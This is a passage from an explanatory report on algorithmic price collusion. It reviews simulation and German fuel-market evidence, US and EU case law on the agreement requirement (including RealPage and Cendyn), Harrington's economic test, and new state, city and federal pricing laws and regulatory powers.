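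Shared software does have detectable effects in other markets. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* found that electricity bids prepared by the same provider move together more than bids prepared by different providers. Copies of one program may react alike to the same news, so this is not in itself evidence of collusion. The same paper cites a rental housing study by Calder-Wang and Kim, which found that a common pricing algorithm takes competitors' profits into account. If so, the software sets rents partly as a single owner of the competing buildings would.

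No one knows what competitive prices would have been. The German study compares margins between stations and over time, not with a competitive benchmark. To calculate the profit-gain index used in the experiments, a researcher would need each station's costs and a reliable model of demand. German regulators suspected tacit collusion before they introduced price reporting in 2013, so the software may have strengthened coordination that people had already begun.

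The German study is good evidence that competition weakened once all the stations in a market used pricing software. The year's delay gives some reason to think that learning played a part. But the study does not establish autonomous collusion, because matching rules, a common supplier or the owners' own decisions could have produced much the same prices.

### How long learning would take

The programs in the early experiments took around a million rounds to settle. A petrol station that changes its price once an hour would take about 114 years to make a million changes. The real rate may be a little lower. PYMNTS reports that German fuel prices changed about 18 times a day by early 2024, and at that rate a million changes would take about 152 years.

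Newer methods reach high prices faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested programs called soft actor-critics in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. These programs use neural networks instead of a table, so what they learn about one price also changes their estimates for similar prices. They reached high prices in about 50,000 rounds, which would take a little under six years at one price change an hour.

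They also colluded less. The average profit-gain index was about 0.30, compared with 0.85 in Calvano and colleagues' main case. When Frick forced a program to undercut its rival for one round, the cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of tests. That figure is limited evidence of collusion, because it was 41 percent after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive and sellers had little to gain from changing them. The stronger evidence is that in successful runs the rival punished the cut and prices then recovered. Where a cut was profitable, the seller usually gained very little.

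Frick also mentions a much faster result with PPO, the method that moved towards competitive prices in Bichler and colleagues' experiments. PPO programs reached more than 80 percent of the possible profit gain in around 5,000 rounds, or about seven months of hourly price changes. They did so by charging high prices whatever the rival did, which leaves them vulnerable to a competitor that undercuts them.

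In Germany, margins began to rise after roughly a year, or fewer than 9,000 hourly price changes, less than a fifth of what Frick's soft actor-critics needed. Training on historical data could explain part of the difference, as could a supplier pooling data from the hundreds of stations it serves. But a program would learn little from past prices set mostly by people about how another learning program will respond. The mismatch is a problem both for using the experiments as a guide to real markets and for the view that the German programs did what the simulated ones do.

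### Sellers that change prices at different times

In most simulations, sellers set their prices at the same moment, which real sellers rarely do. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) had two Q-learning programs each update its price at its own random times, and varied how often the two updated together.

Pricing programs with no memory of past prices stopped colluding when they updated at independent times. When they update simultaneously, both can drift back to a high price at about the same time and find it profitable. When they update independently, one program raises its price while the other's is still low, so the first loses sales and learns to lower its price again. This counts against one kind of high price seen in simulations, the kind that arises without programs punishing each other for price cuts.

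Among programs that could respond to each other, collusion remained strong even when they updated at fully independent times, provided each received its rival's current price. When each received only the rival's average price since its own last update, collusion was weak unless the two usually updated together. German petrol stations publish their current prices, so different update times would probably give drivers there little protection.

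Rules that bring price changes together may backfire by raising prices or margins. Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously once a day since 2001, and Conjeaud and colleagues report that most academic studies associate the scheme with higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany limited stations to one price rise a day in 2026. A joint study by the research institute ZEW Mannheim and the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE) compared about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change. A single increase around midday replaced seven or eight daily price spikes, and margins rose significantly, particularly on petrol. The study covers a short period and does not separate the effect of software from that of people adapting to the rule.

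### What language models change

Language models are already trained before they are used, so the objection that learning takes too long largely does not apply to them. At one price change an hour, the 300 rounds in Fish and colleagues' experiments would take less than two weeks. These models also do not have to rebuild a table of estimates from scratch when costs or demand change.

Other objections still apply, including those about differences between sellers. Fish and colleagues' models also set their prices at the same time, and the result may differ for sellers who update at different times. The German data end in 2018, before firms could have used such models, so they cannot show whether language models collude in practice.

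### What a study would have to observe

Clark and Ershov propose that competition authorities start with a census of which petrol stations use which pricing software. This would replace guesses about adoption and show whether competitors share a supplier. To rule out an ordinary agreement, researchers would also need the settings that owners chose and any messages between the firms, sent directly or through the supplier.

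To find out whether a pricing program had learned its strategy, investigators would need saved copies from different dates. Suppose an early copy undercuts a rival charging a high price, and a later copy, given the same prices and costs, does not. If nobody had rewritten the code or changed the settings in between, the difference must come from learning. Data on costs and sales would help investigators estimate the competitive price. Better still, a supplier could introduce the software in randomly chosen markets, so that the remaining markets showed what prices would have been without it.

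Researchers would also have to find out why prices stayed high, which requires deliberately cutting a price and watching how rivals respond. Bramante (2024) ran a related experiment on Amazon, using a custom-built repricing program to test the competitive effects of commercial ones. A deliberate price cut can reveal retaliation without access to anyone's code, but it can't show whether the rival's program learned to retaliate or was programmed to. To determine that, researchers need the program and its training history. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) points out that regulation determines how much of this an authority can see, and that such access has to be weighed against firms' interest in keeping their data and methods confidential.

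## The agreement requirement and the history of pricing software cases

In a US lawsuit, customers who suspect that pricing software has overcharged them can demand the program and its training records only in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. To reach discovery in a price-fixing case, they usually have to persuade a judge that an unlawful agreement is plausible, with little evidence except prices and the companies' public statements.

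### From parallel prices to an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), the main US law against price fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, and they always require some kind of agreement. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the required agreement as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme" in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a ruling on hotel pricing software. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal in itself, so a claimant need not prove that it harmed competition. For most other agreements, courts apply the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

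Customers rarely find a written agreement, so courts let them rely on circumstantial evidence. This usually begins with parallel conduct, such as competitors raising their prices together, but parallel conduct is not enough to prove an agreement. Two petrol stations may raise prices on the same morning because the wholesale price went up. They may also be colluding tacitly, which is lawful even though drivers pay more. Lawyers usually call this conscious parallelism.

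To show that parallel prices came from an agreement, a claimant needs plus factors, which are further facts that point to one. The Third Circuit names three kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interests, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. The first two are weaker evidence when there are only a few sellers, because all of them have a motive to keep prices high, and declining to undercut may be sensible if rivals would cut their prices too. Cases in such markets therefore tend to depend on what people at the firms told each other or what information they shared.

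The Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* determines how much of this a claimant must set out in the complaint. Customers had accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories, mainly because none had tried to enter. The Court held that this was not enough, since each company might have stayed out for its own reasons. A complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and behaviour that independent firms might equally have chosen does not do that. The facts must raise a "reasonable expectation that discovery will reveal evidence" of an agreement, but they don't have to show that one was probable.

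Competitors that all deal with the same supplier may never need to contact each other. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, the supplier is the hub, and its separate dealings with the competitors are the spokes. A price-fixing claim also requires a rim, which is an agreement among the competitors. The Supreme Court inferred such an agreement in *Interstate Circuit* (1939). A cinema operator had sent eight film distributors a letter demanding minimum ticket prices at other cinemas. The letter named all eight, so each distributor knew that the others had received the same proposal. Each also had good reason to comply only if the others did.

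A pricing software company would make an unusually good hub. Harrington (2026) points out in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* that such a company regularly receives its clients' actual prices, so it can see who is departing from its recommendations, and that it can threaten to withdraw a useful service. It is also harder to expose, because its clients pay it for pricing advice, whereas a poster manufacturer that keeps discussing retail prices with competing shops looks suspicious.

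### Concerted practices in the European Union

EU law prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition. It also prohibits "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, but without reaching an agreement. A concerted practice still requires direct or indirect contact between the firms, followed by market conduct that results from that contact.

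The European Court of Justice applied the agreement requirement to software in *Eturas*, decided in January 2016. Eturas ran an online booking system used by many Lithuanian travel agencies. People at Eturas proposed a 3 percent cap on online discounts. The system's administrator announced the cap to the agencies in a message sent through the system, then changed the software to apply it by default. An agency could still give a bigger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps.

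The Court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice, even if they never replied. They could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing themselves from the practice, reporting it to the authorities, or producing other evidence, such as a record of systematically exceeding the cap. But proof that Eturas had sent the message was not enough to show that a given agency had read it, so the authority needed further evidence of awareness.

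*Eturas* shows how little a firm has to do to become liable in the EU. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) argues that a firm that buys a shared pricing program is more culpable than the travel agencies in that case, because it chose the program and paid for it. The argument requires that the firm knew the supplier was also offering the program to the firm's competitors and had designed it to weaken competition, so someone at the firm still has to know about a common plan.

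### What people did and what the software did

In one of the first cases of this kind, the US Department of Justice sued eight airlines in 1992, together with the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which they owned jointly and which distributed their fares by computer. According to the department, airline staff posted fare increases with a future start date, watched how rivals reacted, and then confirmed, changed or withdrew them. They also used footnote codes to link fares on different routes, so that one airline could offer to end a discount if a rival ended another. The computer system only carried the information. A settlement in 1994 stopped most of these advance announcements, so no court decided whether they amounted to an agreement.

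In the poster cases, sellers made ordinary cartel agreements and used software to carry them out. David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's US marketplace, pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring with other sellers to fix prices. They had agreed to use particular pricing algorithms to coordinate their price changes, and Topkins wrote code that set prices accordingly. In 2016, the CMA found that two British poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site and had configured their repricing software to keep to the agreement. Trod was fined £163,371, and GB eye was not fined because it had reported the cartel. An investigator could have proved either conspiracy without showing that a program had learned anything.

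The software had a larger role in the case against RealPage, a Texas company that recommends apartment rents. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers to the suit in January 2025. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords supplied confidential data on rental applications, new leases, renewals and expected occupancy, knowing that the software was designed to align their prices. They also discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings. RealPage used the data to train its models and to recommend rents to competing landlords. Rules called "guardrails" overrode the models in ways that tended to push rents up.

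The Department of Justice accused RealPage and the landlords of agreeing to share sensitive information and of agreeing to use software that would align their prices. It did not accuse the software of learning to collude. The second accusation stretches the idea of an agreement further than the poster cases did, because each landlord had signed its own contract with RealPage. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on a later settlement with the property manager Willow Bridge, the department bases the accusation partly on the allegation that landlords knew the software was likely to align their prices and used it anyway.

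RealPage settled in November 2025. Its software may no longer use confidential data from competing properties to generate recommendations, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and new models trained on confidential data may not distinguish any areas within the country. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the Justice Department can extend by up to 18 months.

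Fortune (2025) reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing under its deal with the Department of Justice (DOJ). A federal judge in North Carolina had approved the deal by 19 May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). North Carolina's own case was still active when WSOC-TV reported the approval. A group of states has asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal disposes of their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In a separate class action in Tennessee, a court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters, Strupp (2026) reported in November in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

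Under the settlement, RealPage's software may still use competitors' public rents. The programs in the pricing experiments needed only each other's past prices to keep prices high, so the settlement would not prevent the behaviour seen in the laboratory, although it removes the shared confidential data on which the government based its case. The department did not set out to prevent that behaviour, and says that the terms reflect the facts of this case and this industry.

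The Justice Department sued Agri Stats in 2023, and the company settled in 2026. Agri Stats collected detailed figures from meat processors and sold them reports comparing their prices, costs and output. The department alleged that chicken, pork and turkey processors had used these reports to limit competition. The processors supplied the data and decided how to use the reports, and the software only had to compile the figures. Competitors who share enough current information can face liability under Section 1 whether they receive it through a learning system or a table.

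### One hotel program, two appeals

Cendyn sells software that recommends hotel room rates. Guests sued the company and competing casino hotels in Las Vegas and in Atlantic City, and both trial courts dismissed their claims before discovery. The Ninth Circuit upheld the Las Vegas dismissal in August 2025, and the Supreme Court refused to review that decision on 20 April 2026. But the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case in July 2026.

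| | *Gibson* (Las Vegas) | *Cornish-Adebiyi* (Atlantic City) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate software licences together raised prices | Hotels agreed to fix prices through the software |
| Confidential data | No allegation that Cendyn pooled or shared it among hotels | Cendyn allegedly pooled it and used it in every hotel's recommendations |
| Recommendations accepted | 90%, according to Cendyn's marketing | 90%, according to the complaint |
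| Period of adoption | About ten years | About fourteen years |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Case returns to the trial court |

The courts were answering different questions. The Las Vegas guests had alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy but dropped that claim on appeal. Writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Bea (2025) said that hotels would undoubtedly break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's recommendations. But the appeal concerned only the individual licences, which did not limit how the hotels competed. Bea compared Cendyn to a market research firm that several hotels hire. The hotels might all learn that guests like to sleep late and charge for a later check-out, but each would still want to win guests from the others.

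Bea wrote in footnotes that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others, and that the court was not deciding whether a firm restrains trade when it independently gives a third party binding control over its prices. The second question did not arise because the Las Vegas hotels could reject Cendyn's recommendations.

The Atlantic City guests did allege pooling. They said that each hotel's system continuously sent its current prices and occupancy to Cendyn, whose software combined them with competitors' prices and occupancy, and that each hotel knew the others were doing this too. The trial court wanted more detail on how the algorithm exchanged information. The Third Circuit thought this demand unreasonable, because the guests could hardly explain proprietary software that they had not yet been able to examine.

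The judges then found several plus factors. Casino hotels have an extra reason to fill their rooms, since guests also gamble. Yet between 2017 and 2019, according to the complaint, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 percent while their room revenue rose by about 22 percent. A hotel that expected rivals to undercut it would have been unwise to keep its rates up. A former Cendyn executive had also publicly encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for the high rates.

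Tacit collusion is another possible explanation, since hotel managers, like programs, could learn that rivals will respond to a price cut. The judges recognised elsewhere in the opinion that tacit collusion happens in markets with few sellers. Their reasoning is stronger where it relies on the alleged pooling and on what the hotels knew about it.

Harrington disputes part of that too. In the 2026 article, published before the Third Circuit ruled, he argues that giving confidential data to a software company is not a plus factor. A hotel could benefit from better price recommendations even if no competitor used the service, so supplying its data is consistent with acting alone. He adds that the hotel could not realistically work out its rivals' data from the prices recommended to it. This second point is less reassuring than the first, because software can use a rival's secret plans to soften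 competition without revealing them to anybody.

The 90 percent acceptance rate is also ambiguous. In both cases the figure comes from Cendyn's own claims about its clients, and the Las Vegas record did not show how often the hotels followed its recommendations. Hotels might accept nearly every recommendation because they have agreed to, or because the advice is good. The Atlantic City complaint also alleged that Cendyn scored hotels on how often they overrode its prices and restricted overrides to cases of "need and extreme circumstances". If true, this makes it more likely that the hotels had agreed to accept the recommendations.

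The hotels argued that adopting the software was unlikely to have been a conspiracy because they adopted it at different times between 2004 and 2018. The Third Circuit replied in a footnote that AI tools adapt to new data, so "collusive conduct may occur at later points in time". A court therefore need not look for a conspiracy on the day of purchase, which could matter for learning systems because their behaviour changes after a firm installs them. But the judges tied the later collusion to competitors beginning to share confidential data with the software, and did not suggest that a program could form an agreement by itself.

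Both rulings concern pleadings, so the judges had to assume that the guests' factual allegations were true, and neither court found out how the software worked. Since both cases concern the same products, Cendyn quite possibly pooled data in both cities or in neither. Discovery in the Atlantic City case may settle that question, and the guests will then need evidence for their allegations.

### Two learning programs without a hub

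In every case from the airlines to the hotels, the claimants could point to something that people had exchanged, proposed or knowingly joined. There is nothing like that in the example of the two petrol stations that separately leased learning programs. Suppose the programs come from different suppliers, and each receives only its own station's sales data and the prices both stations display publicly. The owners never communicate, and neither knows what the other uses. When prices rise, a group of drivers sues under Section 1.

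The drivers can show parallel conduct, because both prices rose and stayed high. They can also show a motive, since both stations earned more, but any two neighbouring stations would have the same motive. To show conduct against self-interest, they might argue that an independent station would have undercut its rival. The stations can draw a good answer from the experiments. If their programs punish price cuts as Calvano and colleagues' did, each station does best by keeping its price up, even without a promise from the other.

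There is no evidence of a traditional conspiracy. The owners exchanged no assurances or confidential data, and their two suppliers are unconnected, so there is no hub. The drivers might argue that the prices themselves were the messages, as the Justice Department did in the airline case, but the airlines had posted future fares that they could withdraw before any customer paid them. A station's displayed price is a real offer, and a station that raises its price alone loses customers immediately. Courts have long treated watching such prices and responding to them as lawful.

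The claim therefore fails at the rim, the alleged agreement among competitors. This most likely happens before discovery, so the drivers never see the programs. Laboratory evidence makes their position worse, because the more convincingly it shows that learning programs can reach high prices without communicating, the less a high price suggests that people conspired. An expert who testifies to that result has explained how these prices could have arisen without an agreement, which is an argument for dismissal under *Twombly*.

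In Bea's analysis, the two owners would not have an agreement merely because each had read the experiments, learned that the other was using similar software, and hoped for the same result. A firm may adopt a product knowing that its competitors have adopted it, as long as they have not agreed to do so. It would also not be enough for one owner to notice after six months that the programs had stopped undercutting each other and leave its own running. An email proposing that both stations switch on their programs to end a price war could be evidence of an agreement, particularly if the other owner accepted.

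A public announcement falls somewhere in between. For example, one owner might tell a trade magazine that its new software will match any price cut within minutes. Harrington notes that US courts have been reluctant to infer an agreement from public announcements alone, even egregious ones.

The drivers could also challenge each station's decision to give a supplier binding control of its prices, a question that Bea left open. They would then have a contract to point to, but it would be between a station and its supplier, not between competitors, so the rule against price fixing would not apply. The drivers would have to show that the contract itself restrained competition, which is difficult if each program only tries to earn as much as possible for its own station.

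The claim would probably fail in the EU as well. The travel agencies in *Eturas* received a proposal from which they could have distanced themselves, whereas the petrol stations received none and only adapted to each other's prices, which EU law allows. Covering this case would require a much broader reading of "contact" or a law that changes the requirement, such as those in the next section.

### An economic test for agreement

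When competing firms do share a supplier, prices may reveal whether they agreed to use its software. Harrington proposes a test based on how the supplier would design the program. In his model, many firms sell similar products, and demand varies, as it does between busy and quiet nights at a hotel. A firm that charges pᵢ while its rivals charge P on average sells

a − b pᵢ + d P,

where a is the current strength of demand, and b is larger than d. Each unit costs c. Firms on their own cannot adjust prices to every change in a, but the software can. The supplier charges a fee for it, so it designs the program to make firms willing to pay as much as possible.

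Suppose first that each firm decides independently whether to subscribe. It will pay up to the difference between its profit with the software and its profit without it, given what the others do. If the supplier builds a high average price into the program, subscribers gain from each other's high prices. But a firm that stays out gains even more, because it can undercut them. The high price therefore makes a subscription less attractive, and the supplier does better to leave the average price at the competitive level and make its money by matching prices to demand. With μ as the average of a, that price is

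(μ + bc) / (2b − d),

however many firms subscribe.

Now suppose that the firms have agreed to subscribe together or not at all. None of them can stay out and undercut the rest, so the supplier can design the program to maximise their joint profit, as a cartel manager would. The more firms take part, the fewer outsiders there are to undercut them, and the higher the best price becomes. If θ is the share of firms taking part, and c is zero to keep the formula short, the subscribers' average price is

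2bμ / [2b(2b − d(1 + θ)) + d²θ(1 − θ)].

For an illustration, let μ be 12, b be 1 and d be ½.

| Share of firms using the software | Average price if they subscribe independently | Average price if they subscribe by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.00 | 8.58 |
| 50% | 8.00 | 9.37 |
| 75% | 8.00 | 10.45 |
| 100% | 8.00 | 12.00 |

The test is whether subscribers' average price rises as more firms subscribe. An economist would compare markets or periods with different rates of adoption, allowing for other influences on price. Harrington considered comparing subscribers with non-subscribers instead, but the two groups may have different costs. He offers the test as a plus factor to use alongside other evidence. Where the data are public, claimants could run it before discovery. In the 2026 article, he suggests that a positive result, together with a shared supplier, could be enough to survive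 a motion to dismiss. After discovery, an expert could examine the program to see whether it recommends higher prices when more competitors use it.

A supplier that knew about the test could try to defeat it by keeping prices flat as adoption grew. But the program would then earn less for its users, so the supplier could not charge as much for it. Harrington therefore expects the test to keep some of its power even if suppliers know courts use it.

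The test works only if adoption varies, which it cannot do in a market with only two firms, because an agreement there means that both subscribe. If firms with high costs adopt first, prices may look highest when adoption is low, which would hide an agreement. The test also misses a cartel that includes every firm, including those that don't use the software, because prices are then at the monopoly level whatever the adoption rate.

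Harrington cites the German petrol study as proof that economists can carry out the test. But his argument assumes a shared supplier, which the study could not confirm, so the study's result is weak evidence of an agreement to adopt one supplier's program.

The test does not cover the two petrol stations with different suppliers, and Harrington treats collusion that programs learn by themselves as a separate problem. The test could also mislead a court when firms share a supplier. In the model, the program sets prices according to demand alone and does not react to a rival's last price, so it cannot punish a price cut. If several firms independently subscribed to a program that could learn to punish cuts, prices might rise with adoption simply because more sellers would respond to a cut. The test would then indicate an agreement that nobody had made, and a court that relied on it could punish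 firms for conduct that Section 1 allows.

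## Laws and proposals that do without proof of agreement

A legislature that wanted to help the drivers could drop the agreement requirement, weaken it, or rely on a regulator whose powers don't depend on it. American states and cities have passed pricing laws since 2024, most of them about rented housing and prompted by RealPage. These laws mainly target competitors that share software or confidential data. A program can learn to collude without either, so whether a law covers such a program depends on the law's exact wording.

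### California's common pricing algorithms

California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law, to deal with "common pricing algorithms" in every industry. *Business and Professions Code section 16729* defines one as any methodology "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price. The data need not be confidential, and the users need not compete with each other. Read literally, the definition could cover both petrol stations' programs even though they come from different suppliers, because each supplier presumably has other customers. It could also cover a language model that two sellers separately ask for prices.

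But using such an algorithm is not unlawful in itself. One rule forbids using or distributing it as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy to restrain trade, so the drivers would still have to prove an agreement. Another forbids using or distributing it while coercing someone else to adopt the price it recommends. That rule does not require an agreement, and a supplier might break it by threatening to cut off stations that override its prices. The coercion rule probably does not apply to a program that punishes a rival's price cuts, because the program puts pressure on the rival without recommending a price to it.

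The legislature seems to have meant to leave such programs alone. According to its analysis of the bill, quoted in Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, businesses using their own proprietary pricing tools "remain unaffected". Other versions of the bill went further. One draft from the California Legislature (2025) would have banned any pricing algorithm that used, or was trained with, nonpublic competitor data, even without an agreement. A committee analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version that expressly included machine learning and covered processes that used "substantially similar" data and performed a substantially similar function. That might have included two separate learning programs using the same public prices. The bill's author narrowed it to spare typical business practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Algorithmic Pricing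 Restrictions Pass California Legislature* (2025).

AB 325 would help the drivers most at the start of a lawsuit. A complaint under the Cartwright Act must still make an agreement plausible, but it no longer needs facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". The Division of Petroleum Market Oversight explained this to petrol companies in a letter, *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025). Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, sum up the change as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard". A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

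If the drivers survived a motion to dismiss, they could demand the programs and their training records. They would probably discover that the programs had learned to collude by themselves, and lose the case. But the case might still produce the first good evidence of autonomous collusion in a real market. The drivers would do better to sue in a state court, because a federal court follows its own procedural rules and might still apply *Twombly*.

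### Rent laws in New York, Connecticut and the cities

New York treats the use of certain software as an agreement. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) applies to software with a "coordinating function", meaning it collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from at least two separate landlords, analyses them, and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who "knowingly or with reckless disregard" sets rents based on such recommendations is considered to have made an unlawful agreement. A separate provision covers anyone who facilitates an agreement among landlords not to compete, including by licensing such software.

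As worded, the landlord provision could cover a program that learns alone. It applies to public as well as confidential rents and does not require the landlord to know that any other landlord uses the software. The mental-state requirement seems to be about what the software does with landlords' data, so a tenant would not have to prove that the landlord expected rents to rise. But a landlord might argue that a program reading public listings does not collect prices "from" other landlords, or that a program that sets rents directly does not recommend them.

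The provision also covers software that has no effect on rents, and this breadth may have made it harder to defend in court. RealPage sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, arguing that the law violated its First Amendment right to free speech. On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the landlord provision. Devlin (2026) explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that Caproni held the software's recommendations to be commercial speech. A law restricting them must therefore pass intermediate scrutiny, which requires a reasonable fit between the law and its goals. Caproni thought RealPage would probably show that this law lacked that fit. She called the decision a "close call" and, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*, considered RealPage only "marginally" likely to win.

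MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026) reports that James had argued that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct and that landlords who use the recommendations create a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that she asked the judge to reconsider after the ruling and that RealPage opposed the request in October.

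If other courts adopt Caproni's view, legislatures could find it harder to rely on laboratory evidence. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Edenfield v. Fane*, a government that restricts commercial speech must show by more than speculation that the harm is real. New York can at least point to what landlords allegedly did with RealPage. A state that banned recommendations from independent learning programs would have to rely on simulations and on studies like the German one, which cannot show that any program learned to collude. A ban on software that sets prices itself might be easier to defend, because such software gives no advice.

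Connecticut's narrower law forbids using a "revenue management device" to set rents or occupancy levels, but only if the device uses nonpublic competitor information, according to Baker McKenzie's *Connecticut passes state antitrust statute* (2026). A landlord would therefore comply if their program learned to keep rents high by using advertised rents alone.

Several city ordinances have a similar limit, and tenants have begun to sue under them. In July and August 2026, a San Francisco tenant sued Greystar for allegedly using RealPage and Yardi software in breach of a local ban, and a San Diego tenant sued UDR for allegedly using RealPage software in breach of another. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) calls such bans a potentially "simpler path to liability" than antitrust law. San Francisco's ordinance bans software that uses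 nonpublic competitor information to advise on rents. It allows penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, and each month of use for each home may count separately. A landlord who used banned software in a 200-home building for a year could face penalties of up to $2.4 million. Tenants in Seattle are suing landlords and software companies under an ordinance against "coordinating services", with penalties of up to $7,500 per violation.

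These tenants don't have to prove that landlords agreed with one another, so the arguments will probably be about data and dates. Morgan Lewis advises landlords to document which products each property used, what data those products used, and when the suppliers disabled any banned features. A landlord can defend itself with these records even if its software raised rents.

### The federal bill

Senator Amy Klobuchar said at a 2023 hearing that "most courts require proof of an explicit agreement", and that there may be no such agreement when a computer coordinates the prices (quoted in Sethi, *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*). Her Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, has not become law. It would ban pricing algorithms that use or are trained on competitors' nonpublic data, and would presume an agreement when competitors share sensitive information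 through an algorithm to raise prices.

Neither rule would cover the problem Klobuchar described if the programs used only public prices. Other parts of the bill would do more about learned collusion, by requiring companies to disclose that they use algorithms to set prices and allowing antitrust agencies to audit those algorithms. An agency could then examine both petrol stations' programs before anyone had shown that the owners agreed.

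### Regulators that need no agreement

Britain already has a power of this kind. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can open a market investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a market's structure, or the way firms or customers behave in it, prevents, restricts or distorts competition. The CMA can require firms to hand over documents and data. If it finds harm to competition, it can order firms to change their behaviour or sell part of their business, even if nobody has broken the law.

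The Competition Commission, which the CMA replaced in 2014, used this power against tacit collusion among people. In January of that year, it found that the three largest cement producers in Great Britain were coordinating. It did not need to prove that they had agreed to do so. It ordered one of them, Lafarge Tarmac, to sell a cement plant, and it restricted the publication of market data and the use of letters announcing price rises. These measures made it harder for the producers to predict and follow one another.

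The CMA could investigate the two petrol stations in much the same way. A rise in margins, together with experiments on similar programs, might give it reasonable grounds for suspicion. It could then obtain the programs and test how they respond to each other. Laboratory evidence alone would not be enough to order a remedy, because the CMA would first need to find harm in the actual market. An investigation can also take 18 months or more, and it does not compensate drivers for what they have already overpaid.

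The closest American equivalent is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not mention agreements. Its main limit comes from *du Pont v. FTC* (1984), a case about lead additives for petrol. Producers had given customers early notice of price rises and promised that no other customer would pay less. The FTC believed that these practices made it easier to avoid price competition. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the FTC's order because the producers had adopted the practices independently. The court held that, without an agreement, the FTC must show some sign of oppressiveness, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent, legitimate business reason.

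The station owners have an obvious business reason for using their software, which saves work and responds quickly to changes in cost. The FTC could answer that another program would have done both without learning to punish price cuts. To prove this, it could test the two programs in the same simulated markets and compare how well they tracked costs and demand. If only the owners' program colluded and the other tracked costs and demand as well, the owners' reason for using pricing software would not explain why they chose the one that colluded. But *du Pont* does not clearly establish that a firm must choose the less harmful of two useful products, particularly if it did not know that one was more harmful.

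In a more recent case, the FTC accuses Amazon of using an algorithm called Project Nessie to raise prices where it predicted that other online stores would follow. A judge allowed the claim to proceed in 2024. But Sethi notes that the court treated Nessie as conduct by a single firm, which Section 5 covers only if the FTC also shows anticompetitive intent. Two owners who merely told their programs to maximise profit would be harder to pursue than a company that allegedly designed its software to make rivals follow. Customers also cannot bring their own claims under Section 5.

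### Outlawing the strategy itself

Courts look for communication between competitors partly because they cannot observe a manager's strategy directly, but they can examine a pricing program, or feed it prices and record its output. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), Harrington therefore proposed making certain pricing algorithms illegal in themselves, whether or not the firms using them had communicated.

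To decide which properties to forbid, researchers would run learning programs in simulated markets until some pairs settled on competitive prices and others on higher ones. They would look for properties found only in the second group, then rerun the simulations with those properties forbidden to see how prices changed. This is the most direct way yet proposed to turn laboratory evidence into a legal rule, because the rule could be written before anyone was harmed.

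Sethi thinks courts can reach a similar result without a new law. He says they tolerate tacit collusion because parallel prices are ambiguous evidence and because the available remedies, regulating prices or suppressing public price information, are poor. He argues that neither reason applies to pricing algorithms, since experts can test them and courts can order firms to stop using the collusive ones. He would treat the use of a collusive algorithm as a "tacit agreement", unlawful under the existing Sherman Act. The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, has also argued for reviving the concept of tacit agreement.

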